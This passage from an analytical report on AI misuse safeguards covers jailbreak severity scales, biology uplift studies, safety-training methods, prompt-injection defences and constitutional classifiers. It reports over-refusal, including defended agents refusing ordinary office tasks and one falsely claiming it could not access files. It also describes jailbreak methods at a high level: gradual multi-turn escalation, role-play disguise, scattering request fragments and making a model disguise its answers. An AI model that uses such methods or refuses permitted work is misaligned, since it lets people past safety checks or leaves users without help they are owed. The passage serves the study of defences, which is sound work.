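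The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how the Forum scores each from zero to three.

| Axis | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
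|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score for expert-level output, or for speeding up experts a good deal | Top score if the model does about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | Zero if the technique works on a single vulnerability | Zero for one action or target, three for unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Zero if skilled people must steer it, three if a novice can use it with little effort |
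| Ease of discovery | Top score if public, zero if it takes months of specialist work | Three if anyone can look it up, zero if it takes great expense or privileged access |

In both schemes, a jailbreak scores low if it gives attackers nothing they could not already get. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

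Output also scores lower on Anthropic's scale if an expert must sort the good results from the bad, because the attacker then has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The Forum's version distinguishes less clearly between hacking skill and prompting skill. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets zero for ease of deployment if highly knowledgeable people must steer it, and that knowledge could be of either kind.

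Adding the scores also hides differences between the axes. One jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain and 1 for ease of weaponization, while another scores 1 and 4. If their other scores match, they get the same total, though the first mainly helps experienced intruders and the second mainly helps amateurs. A developer deciding which group to worry about more needs the separate scores.

An easy jailbreak may add little capability, as in the incident behind Anthropic's draft. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found that Claude Fable 5 would do tasks from an attack exercise if the request presented them as repairing code. This took almost no jailbreak skill. The US government restricted exports of the model, which was unavailable for three weeks. But the capability gain was apparently small, because less capable models,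 including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same security flaws.

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but admitted it knew little about the specifics. Anthropic also clearly stood to benefit from a scale that would rate its own incident low. Neither framework is an agreed standard yet. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on version 1.0 before then.

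### Accidents, casual misuse and funded adversaries

The best-known argument about who is stopped by harmlessness training predates these scales. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, wrote when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. By model alignment they mean methods that change the model itself, above all RLHF. They make three claims:

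- Alignment has largely solved the problem of chatbots producing toxic text for people who did not ask for it.
- It is pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget.
- Against casual adversaries, such as a teenager who wants help with bullying, it is one useful defence among several.

The evidence on toxicity mostly supports the first claim. The main exception is covert prejudice, such as the dialect bias Hofmann and colleagues found, which causes harm without anyone intending it.

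The second claim matters most for misuse and rests on three premises. A government can train its own model. A scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open model, and perhaps from a closed one. Existing open models are good enough for disinformation and scams. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that RLHF was never a viable defence against skilled adversaries, so it doesn't matter whether they can defeat it.

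The premise about governments is plausible for a rich state, but it doesn't determine which models the state's hackers will use. If Anthropic's attribution is right, GTG-1002 is a state-sponsored group, and it ran its espionage campaign on Claude Code, a commercial product it had to deceive to get past refusals. A state could also steal a model instead of training one. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining the biological capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights. The possibility of theft supports the conclusion for a different reason, which is that a state could retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals.

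The premise about open models holds for tasks that don't need the best model available, such as scams, but is weaker where the newest capabilities matter. In late 2025, AISI cited external data putting the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months. During that time, anyone who wants the newest capabilities has to use a closed model, where refusals can hinder them. This delay helps a good deal when defenders can use it to repair software, but less where defences take years to build.

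The gap also varies from task to task. In the Fable 5 incident it was apparently zero, because Kimi K2.7 could already do what the jailbreak unlocked. An average lag on general tests may be a poor guide to the lag in virology or hacking.

The premise that a small budget is enough to jailbreak a model was close to true of every model when Narayanan and colleagues wrote, but it no longer is. FAR.AI's search broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An adversary with a few hundred dollars can therefore jailbreak some leading models, but not all of them. That may be enough if one of the models they can jailbreak is capable of the task.

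For the third claim, Narayanan and colleagues point out that ordinary people use products and lack the time or expertise to modify an open model. A company can scan for known attack strings, watch for abuse and block accounts. They compare these defenses to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage, unlike software security, where one failure can be disastrous. They expected the comparison to content moderation to fit less well as AI systems gained autonomy, and it does now that a model can carry out much of an intrusion itself.

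Their advice not to depend on alignment against catastrophic misuse has held up, but "pointless" is too strong. They sort adversaries largely by resources, so a biologist with some savings and no jailbreaking experience falls into much the same group as an intelligence agency. If the most capable model refuses, that biologist may have to use a worse one, hire help or make repeated attempts that the company could notice.

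### What novices gain from a model

Refusals prevent harm only if the withheld answers would have helped someone cause it. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who have a language model with people who have only the tools they would otherwise use. Three studies of novices in biology gave very different results.

| Study | People | Task | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
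| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Baseline |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing a sequence of laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had people work on eight sets of problems with and without language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They allowed up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with the models and without them. Another 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience did coding tasks. Most of them did a single task, either with the models or without.

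The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Novices' accuracy was 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as many correct answers, which is still a large gain. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts without them.

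The models gave no advantage on one virology design task, for which participants received the key scientific paper and did not have to search for it. This suggests that much of the models' value came from finding the right information. On most of the tests, the models alone also outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants given models showed no sign of difficulty overcoming safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. But the figure comes from software that analysed participants' free-text answers, so a person who never mentioned safeguards would count among the 89.6%. Many may never have been refused, because test questions in biology are often harmless in themselves. Some participants also had experience evaluating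 models and writing prompts. The result shows that safeguards rarely hindered this work, but not that novices can easily get around refusals of openly dangerous requests.

AISI's estimate of 4.7 is also an odds ratio, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group would write a feasible protocol, this ratio implies that about 34% of the group with models would. If 50% of the internet group would, the share with models rises to about 82%. AISI scored the protocols on a ten-point scale and confirmed some of them in a laboratory. The laboratory confirmation makes the scoring more credible, but it doesn't mean that the non-experts could have carried out their protocols.

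Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals, safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no protocols or human guidance. Together, their tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

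Four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks, but the models seemed to help with the easier stages. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and those who succeeded with models did so about six days sooner. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

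The safety classifiers were off in this trial, so they can't explain the small effect, but turning them off does not remove refusals trained into the models. Ordinary users at the time might have had even less help.

### Why the novice results diverge

Part of the disagreement is statistical, because Hong and colleagues had only nine completions in total and could not measure the effect precisely. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial gives good reason to doubt a fourfold effect in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

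Time also helps the control group. Suppose that in one afternoon 10% of novices can find a workable plan using the internet and 40% can using a model, a fourfold difference. After eight weeks, the shares might be 80% and 95%. If 7% of those with a plan then manage the practical work, 5.6% of the internet group and about 6.7% of the model group succeed. The large early advantage in finding information has shrunk to a difference of about one percentage point in results, which a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss.

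Practical work also exposes errors that a planning exercise may not. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. During the trial, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

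The models in both trials were from about mid-2025, and later ones may help more. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a written virology exercise from 2026. From the oldest model to the newest, participants made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. No participant produced a complete protocol. Participants did clearly better with Mythos Preview, but they did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always help more.

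The laboratory result probably applies less to hacking, where the whole job is done on a computer and an agent can do some of the practical work. Novices with model-written code got further on offensive tasks in the study by Che and colleagues, even with models from the same period.

### Whether experts gain more

Experts will probably benefit more than novices from a model, and sooner as models improve. An expert knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and can supply a step that the model gets wrong. A novice has to trust the answers, so a model may need to be nearly free of serious errors before it can guide a novice through a long project. A model can save an expert time well before it becomes that reliable.

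Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, described in June 2026, support this view. Expert chemistry testers found arithmetic errors that they had to check by hand. The model presented figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or made them up, and carrying out its plans for larger-scale production required trained chemists. Anthropic concluded that the model provided more capability to users who had more expertise and were better at drawing answers out of it.

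Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it was not fully confident that the model had. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

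Anthropic's attention has shifted towards experts. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that Anthropic considered its existing safeguards for bioweapons queries no longer sufficient because it was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on whether a model can replace or accelerate expert researchers. Anthropic thought the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people without the ability to develop such weapons, but it was unsure about those who already had expertise.

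In another of Anthropic's exercises, six two-person teams had 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease with the help of Mythos 5. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists, yet two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

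Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If so, the generalists gained more from it. But there were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have outperformed the generalists if no team had used it. The generalists also had doctorates, so they were novices only compared with world-leading specialists, and every team had an expert on hand to help it get the most out of the model.

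In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. The model helped here too, although Anthropic calls the participants non-experts. Results like these fit the idea that the people who gain most are trained enough to judge an answer but lack the specialist knowledge a project needs. They provide little evidence about people with no training.

A counterargument is that experts need the model less because they have the literature, their colleagues and their own experience. A model may only help them do sooner what they would have done anyway. Saving an expert two months is a different kind of uplift from making an incapable person capable. The principle behind the Log4Shell example applies to people as well as tools. A model's contribution is what it adds to what the user could already do, which may be close to nothing on tasks an expert has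 mastered.

Even so, few experts have mastered every part of a large project. The virologists who averaged about 22% on the practical test show how narrow specialist knowledge can be. Speed can matter too, because a faster attacker can try more ideas or reach a target before its defenders repair a flaw. An expert's baseline ability therefore doesn't imply that the model adds little.

No direct comparison settles whether novices and experts respond differently. To settle this, a study would have to give both groups the same harmful-looking tasks, and have each group work without a model, with an ordinary safety-trained model, and with a version that does not refuse. Zhang's participants used models with safeguards, but all were novices in biology. Anthropic's human trials used experts, but mostly with a version of the model that had its harmlessness safeguards removed. Those trials measure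 the help that refusals are meant to withhold, but not how well refusals withhold it from novices or experts.

### A worked example

An invented example shows why the difference between novices and experts matters so much. For each group $g$, let $N_g$ be the number of people who try to cause harm, $b_g$ the share whom refusals stop, $p_g$ the chance that anyone not stopped succeeds, and $h_g$ the harm from one success. The expected harm is

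$$\sum_g N_g\,(1-b_g)\,p_g\,h_g$$

Suppose 10,000 novices and 10 experts try, and that an expert's success does 1,000 times as much harm as a novice's.

| | Novices | Experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |
| Chance of success if not stopped | 1% | 30% | |
| Expected successes without refusals | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| Share stopped by refusals | 98% | 5% | |
| Expected successes with refusals | 2 | 2.85 | 4.85 |
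| Expected harm without refusals | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Expected harm with refusals | 2 | 2,850 | 2,852 |

Refusals cut the number of successes by 95%, from 103 to about 4.9, but they cut total harm by only about 8%, because nearly all of it comes from the experts. A company that counted incidents would think its safeguards excellent even though they prevented little of the damage. The reduction in total harm depends on how much more harm an expert's success does than a novice's. If it did about 36 times as much, refusals would halve the total.

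The example also assumes that experts in the harmful task are good at jailbreaking. If five of the ten had no jailbreak skill, and refusals stopped 98% of those five, total harm would fall by 53% instead of 8%. Total harm may therefore depend as much on how often one person or team has both skills as on how strong the refusals are.

The calculation so far assumes that anyone stopped by refusals does no harm, although some would succeed without the model. Suppose experts would succeed 28% of the time without it and novices 0.1% of the time. The model then adds 0.2 expert successes, or 200 units of harm, and 90 novice successes, or 90 units. Refusals prevent 10 of the experts' 200 units and about 88 of the novices' 90, which is 34% of the harm the model adds. The less experts need the model, the better refusals look by this measure, even if the total harm from experts barely changes.

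The harm ratio probably differs between fields. In network intrusion, a skilled group can pick valuable targets and stay hidden for months, so its successes may well do far more damage than an amateur's. An infectious agent, however, spreads the same way no matter who releases it. If a novice managed to produce the same agent as an expert, the ratio would be 1, and the refusals in this example would prevent 95% of the harm.

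## Attempts to close the gap: stronger training and added safeguards

Developers have tried to make refusals harder for skilled people to get past by changing what models learn in training and by adding safeguards around them. The new training methods have produced large gains in some tests, mainly against attacks similar to those the models trained on. Most of the measured progress against skilled attackers has come from the surrounding safeguards, which have their own drawbacks and failures.

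### Reasoning over written policies

In ordinary preference training, a model sees only which answers were preferred and which were rejected, and has to infer the developer's rules from them. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead trains a reasoning model on the text of the safety policies.

A model first receives a request with the relevant policy and reasons about how the policy applies before answering. A judge model that can also read the policy discards poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy.

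The method targets mismatched generalization. A model that first works out what a disguised request is for can compare that with a rule, even if the wording is new to it. OpenAI reported that its reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The method requires extra computation because the model reasons before each answer.

However, a model's answer does not have to follow from its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which had no such training, helped with ransomware after describing it as a crime in its reasoning. OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, but jailbreaks often worked on it in tests by Brown and colleagues.

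### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to refuse has to decide from the request whether the user is dangerous, which is often impossible. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards the model for giving as much help as it can within a safe answer. A simplified reward would be the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

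$$r=h\times s$$

Suppose someone asks about a dangerous chemical reaction. Full instructions might score $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the hazard that leaves out the quantities and steps might score $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the explanation without having to infer why the user asked.

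SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 handled malicious prompts more safely than o3 and gave more helpful answers. But on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and GPT-4o. Testers inside and outside OpenAI had spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model.

Even so, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release. The security firms NeuralTrust and Tenable each reported getting instructions for a petrol bomb in three or four turns, by starting from an innocent subject and gradually asking for more detail. A third firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6%. The score rose to 57.1% when SPLX added basic safety instructions to the system prompt.

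These reports show that the training can fail in ordinary conversation, but they are weak evidence of serious danger. Instructions for a petrol bomb are easy to find, and security firms benefit from publicity about flaws in a famous product. The gradual approach is more informative than the recipe because it exploits the same weakness as decomposition.

Safe-completion also evaluates outputs only during training. After deployment, the model has to produce safe answers without that check, and an unfamiliar prompt can still elicit an unsafe one.

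### The same answer with and without the disguise

Many jailbreaks disguise a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. Consistency training uses the model's response to the plain request as the target for its response to the disguised one. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of this method on three open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

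They start with two copies of a model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that they train. The teacher gets the plain request $x$ and the student gets the disguised version $\tilde{x}$. The student writes an answer, and for each token $y_t$ the training computes

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 50%, while the teacher would have given it 0.5%. Then $\delta_t$ is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and training makes that token less likely. Nobody has to write a sample refusal, but the method works only if the teacher already refuses the plain request.

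An older form of consistency training fine-tunes the student on refusals the teacher generated in advance. In the on-policy version, the student trains on its own current outputs, including harmful openings. This addresses the same problem as the remedy Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment, but it may only partly solve it, because the teacher scores each token given the student's answer so far. A shallowly aligned teacher would also assign high probability to the later parts of a harmful answer, so most of the training signal would come from the opening.

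The researchers trained each model on about 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play or other fiction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model, saw the target's replies and could make 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table shows the attackers' success rates and the defended models' scores on ordinary tests, before and after on-policy training.

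| Model | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% → 0% | 40.9% → 43.4% | 89.2% → 88.6% | 84.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 1.2% | 57.1% → 37.9% | 80.8% → 59.2% | 84.1% → 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% → 0% | 62.6% → 57.6% | 90.6% → 88.4% | 74.1% → 62.1% |

The fall in attack success is impressive, especially because the attacker could adapt to the defence. But Qwen3-8B's scores fell by 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, which is too much to call "minimal capability degradation". The older method did even more damage to gpt-oss-20b, cutting its mathematics score from 90.6% to 6.8%. That model also resisted every attack, but this proves little because a model so badly damaged would be of little use to an attacker. The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method's resistance to attack, so it is unclear how much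 the new method improves on it.

The attacker also worked from examples of the same kinds of disguise that appeared in the training data. Han and colleagues did not test ciphers or adversarial suffixes, and did not compare their method with RLHF or DPO. The jailbreak training used only harmful requests, so a model might learn to refuse fiction in general, much as Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request framed as role-play.

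### A revised form of DPO

DPO can make a model safer on prompts like its training data without making it much safer on others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, blame part of this on differences between the two answers in a preference pair. They measure how closely the model ties an answer $y$ to a request $x$ by their mutual information:

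$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about each next token without the request, and $H(y\mid x)$ is its uncertainty with the request. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is high when the request makes the answer much more predictable. The researchers treat it as a measure of how well the model comprehends the answer, which is a generous interpretation.

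They calculated it for 20,000 preference pairs and split the pairs into a half with small gaps between the answers and a half with large gaps. They then trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on each half with standard DPO. The pairs with large gaps produced larger reward margins but worse safety. Mistral-7B scored 1.28% better on StrongREJECT and 4% better on XSTest after training on the half with small gaps. As in the earlier experiment where DPO on refusals made models refuse less, success at the training objective did not reliably indicate safety.

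The revised method, B-DPO, keeps all the pairs but changes how strongly each answer counts. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the margin becomes

$$\lambda_w\,s(y_w)-\lambda_l\,s(y_l),\qquad \lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha+I(x,y_l)^\alpha}$$

with $\lambda_l$ as the mirror image of $\lambda_w$ and $\alpha$ controlling the strength of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the mutual information is 3 for the refusal and 1 for the harmful answer, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. Training then pushes less on the refusal and more on the harmful answer.

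Zhao and colleagues report an 8.01% safety improvement over baseline methods for Qwen-2-7B on StrongREJECT, with competitive general abilities. The gain is useful if it holds for larger models. But the two halves of the data may have differed in other ways, such as length or subject, and the loss still covers only prompts in the training set.

### Defence training that damages agents

Training against attacks can teach a model to rely on the same kind of surface clues that cause over-refusal. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) studies how such shortcuts affect agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. These defences differ from harmlessness training because the attacker is usually not the user, but one of them, SecAlign,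 uses the same DPO loss.

The researchers gave agents 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. Llama-3-8B completed 86.6% of them without SecAlign and 63.9% with it. Mistral-7B's completion rate fell from 50.5% to 1.0%. Nearly half of the defended models' first actions were refusals, made before the agents had read any outside text that could contain an attack. One model, asked to find a quarterly report, replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for that.

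The agent software treated each refusal as a temporary fault and tried again, usually with the same result, until the task ran out of steps. Even occasional refusals do more damage to agents than to chatbots. If an agent wrongly refuses 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a 20-step task is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

In a second test, the Llama model's refusal rate on attacks fell from 82.7% to 26.7% with SecAlign, while its refusal rate on harmless technical text rose from zero to 24.6%. The harmless text used security terms in their ordinary sense, as in instructions to "override timeout settings". Li and Zhao conclude that the defence had taught the model to react to surface features instead of recognising threats.

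The drop in refused attacks probably exaggerates the harm to security. The researchers designed the test partly around attacks that an undefended model refuses and a defended one obeys. Many of the attacks were also ordinary jailbreaks, which SecAlign doesn't try to prevent. The extra training may have weakened some of Meta's original harmlessness training, as other further training does.

DPO itself doesn't explain the lost ability either. Meta's own version of SecAlign also uses DPO, and a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with it completed 85.6% of the tasks. The model still seemed to rely on surface cues, because 53.4% of plainly worded attacks succeeded, compared with only 2.8% of attacks that openly tried to remove its restrictions. Careful training can therefore avoid most of the damage to ordinary work, but may still fail to teach the model to recognise every attack.

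### Constitutional classifiers

A separate classifier avoids some of these difficulties. It doesn't have to be helpful or follow the user's instructions, so it largely lacks the competing objectives that many jailbreaks exploit. It can also check the model's output. Anthropic developed its best-known system of this kind to stop universal jailbreaks that would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

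Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain English. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. They then use a model without harmlessness training to write thousands of requests and answers about subjects on both lists. They translate and paraphrase these, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and use another model to generate further attacks. Finally, they add a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms, and fine-tune two language models on the combined data.

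The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. If $\tau$ is the threshold, the system stops the answer at the first token where

$$p_t>\tau$$

A lower $\tau$ stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Unlike shallow alignment, this check continues throughout the answer, so an attacker gains little by getting the model past its usual opening refusal.

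For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions, and an automated grader compared these with an unrestricted model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as the unrestricted model's. Many of the more successful attempts made the question sound harmless or produced very long answers that the grader scored higher for their length, so the scores may overstate how much useful help people got.

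Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an attacker who gets only some of the answers may still fail. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find the missing answers elsewhere, so it's least reliable for experts, who can supply some of them.

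The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use. An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons information, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the model with classifiers blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with only its harmlessness training.

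The researchers also replayed a sample of prompts from the human attacks against several versions of the system, which separates the effects of the layers more clearly. The unrestricted model gave sufficiently harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and harmlessness training reduced this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The initial rate was low because attackers had often changed their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful. Those milder questions also gave the model less reason to refuse, which may explain why its training made so little difference.

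### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic's further tests found weaknesses in the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter fragments of a harmful request through a longer text, and others that make the model disguise its answer, which can then look innocent to a classifier that never sees the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone might find one that reduces capability less.

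Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The rate is about half as high, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Four attacks got the older system to answer every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only attack that did so on the new system took 100 hours.

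In the first test, people failed to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but the prototype refused nearly half of all traffic. People found several universal jailbreaks once Anthropic set classifiers of the same general design to a practical refusal rate.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so the team added a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first stage reads everything and passes about 10% of conversations to the second stage, which decides what to block. Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per conversation and the second costs 3. The average cost is then

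$$1+0.1\times 3=1.3$$

instead of 3 for using the second stage on everything. A false alarm in the first stage costs a little computation but doesn't block anyone, so it can be very sensitive.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. The probe takes a dot product at each token, as in the research on refusal directions, and averages the results over neighbouring tokens. It adds almost no compute because the model has already produced the activations. These can still indicate harm during a successful jailbreak.

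| System | False refusals | Computing cost | Result of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | About 44% of traffic refused | Not practical | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved pair (2025) | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% added to running the model | Over 95% of automated attempts blocked |
| Exchange classifier (2026) | Set to 0.1% on public chats | 50% above the older pair | One universal jailbreak, after 100 hours |
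| Two stages (2026) | Second stage set to 0.1% on public chats | 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some |
| Two stages with probes (2026) | 0.05% of traffic flagged | Over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | None in over 1,700 hours |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed the questions, the bounties and the guarded models between tests, but the falls in cost and false refusals are still large enough to matter. At 0.05%, the system would flag about 500 of every million conversations. That rate will probably be much higher for people who work with dangerous chemicals or pathogens.

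The evidence on robustness is less settled. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. AISI has since found automated attacks that defeat strong classifiers. Attacks are therefore still possible, though the classifiers have made them take much more time and effort.

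### Monitoring, vetted access and missing knowledge

Monitoring can catch misuse that neither training nor a classifier stops. A company can review accounts for patterns over days or weeks, which is how Anthropic found the GTG-1002 campaign. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted state-sponsored groups trying to use its tools for social engineering and malware, according to SC Media. Such reports show that monitoring catches some skilled attackers, but nobody knows how many it misses. It also acts after the model has given at least some help.

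A company that vets its users has less need to guess their purpose. Vetting can lower the share of malicious users, which lets the company answer requests it would have to refuse from the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Claude Fable 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. It intends to keep blocking penetration testing on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Small firms and independent researchers may find it hard to prove that they are.

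Filtering the pretraining data prevents a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with text about dangerous biology removed. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text that had been removed. This resistance makes filtering especially useful for open-weight models. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and filtering doesn't resolve the overlap between dangerous knowledge and legitimate research.

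### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, all users of Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, lost access to it because of a dispute over one bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June with cybersecurity classifiers that it had deliberately made overcautious. They blocked clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls the last group a safety margin and had made it much wider than for any earlier model, so a small classifier error would let through a request in the margin rather than a truly dangerous one.

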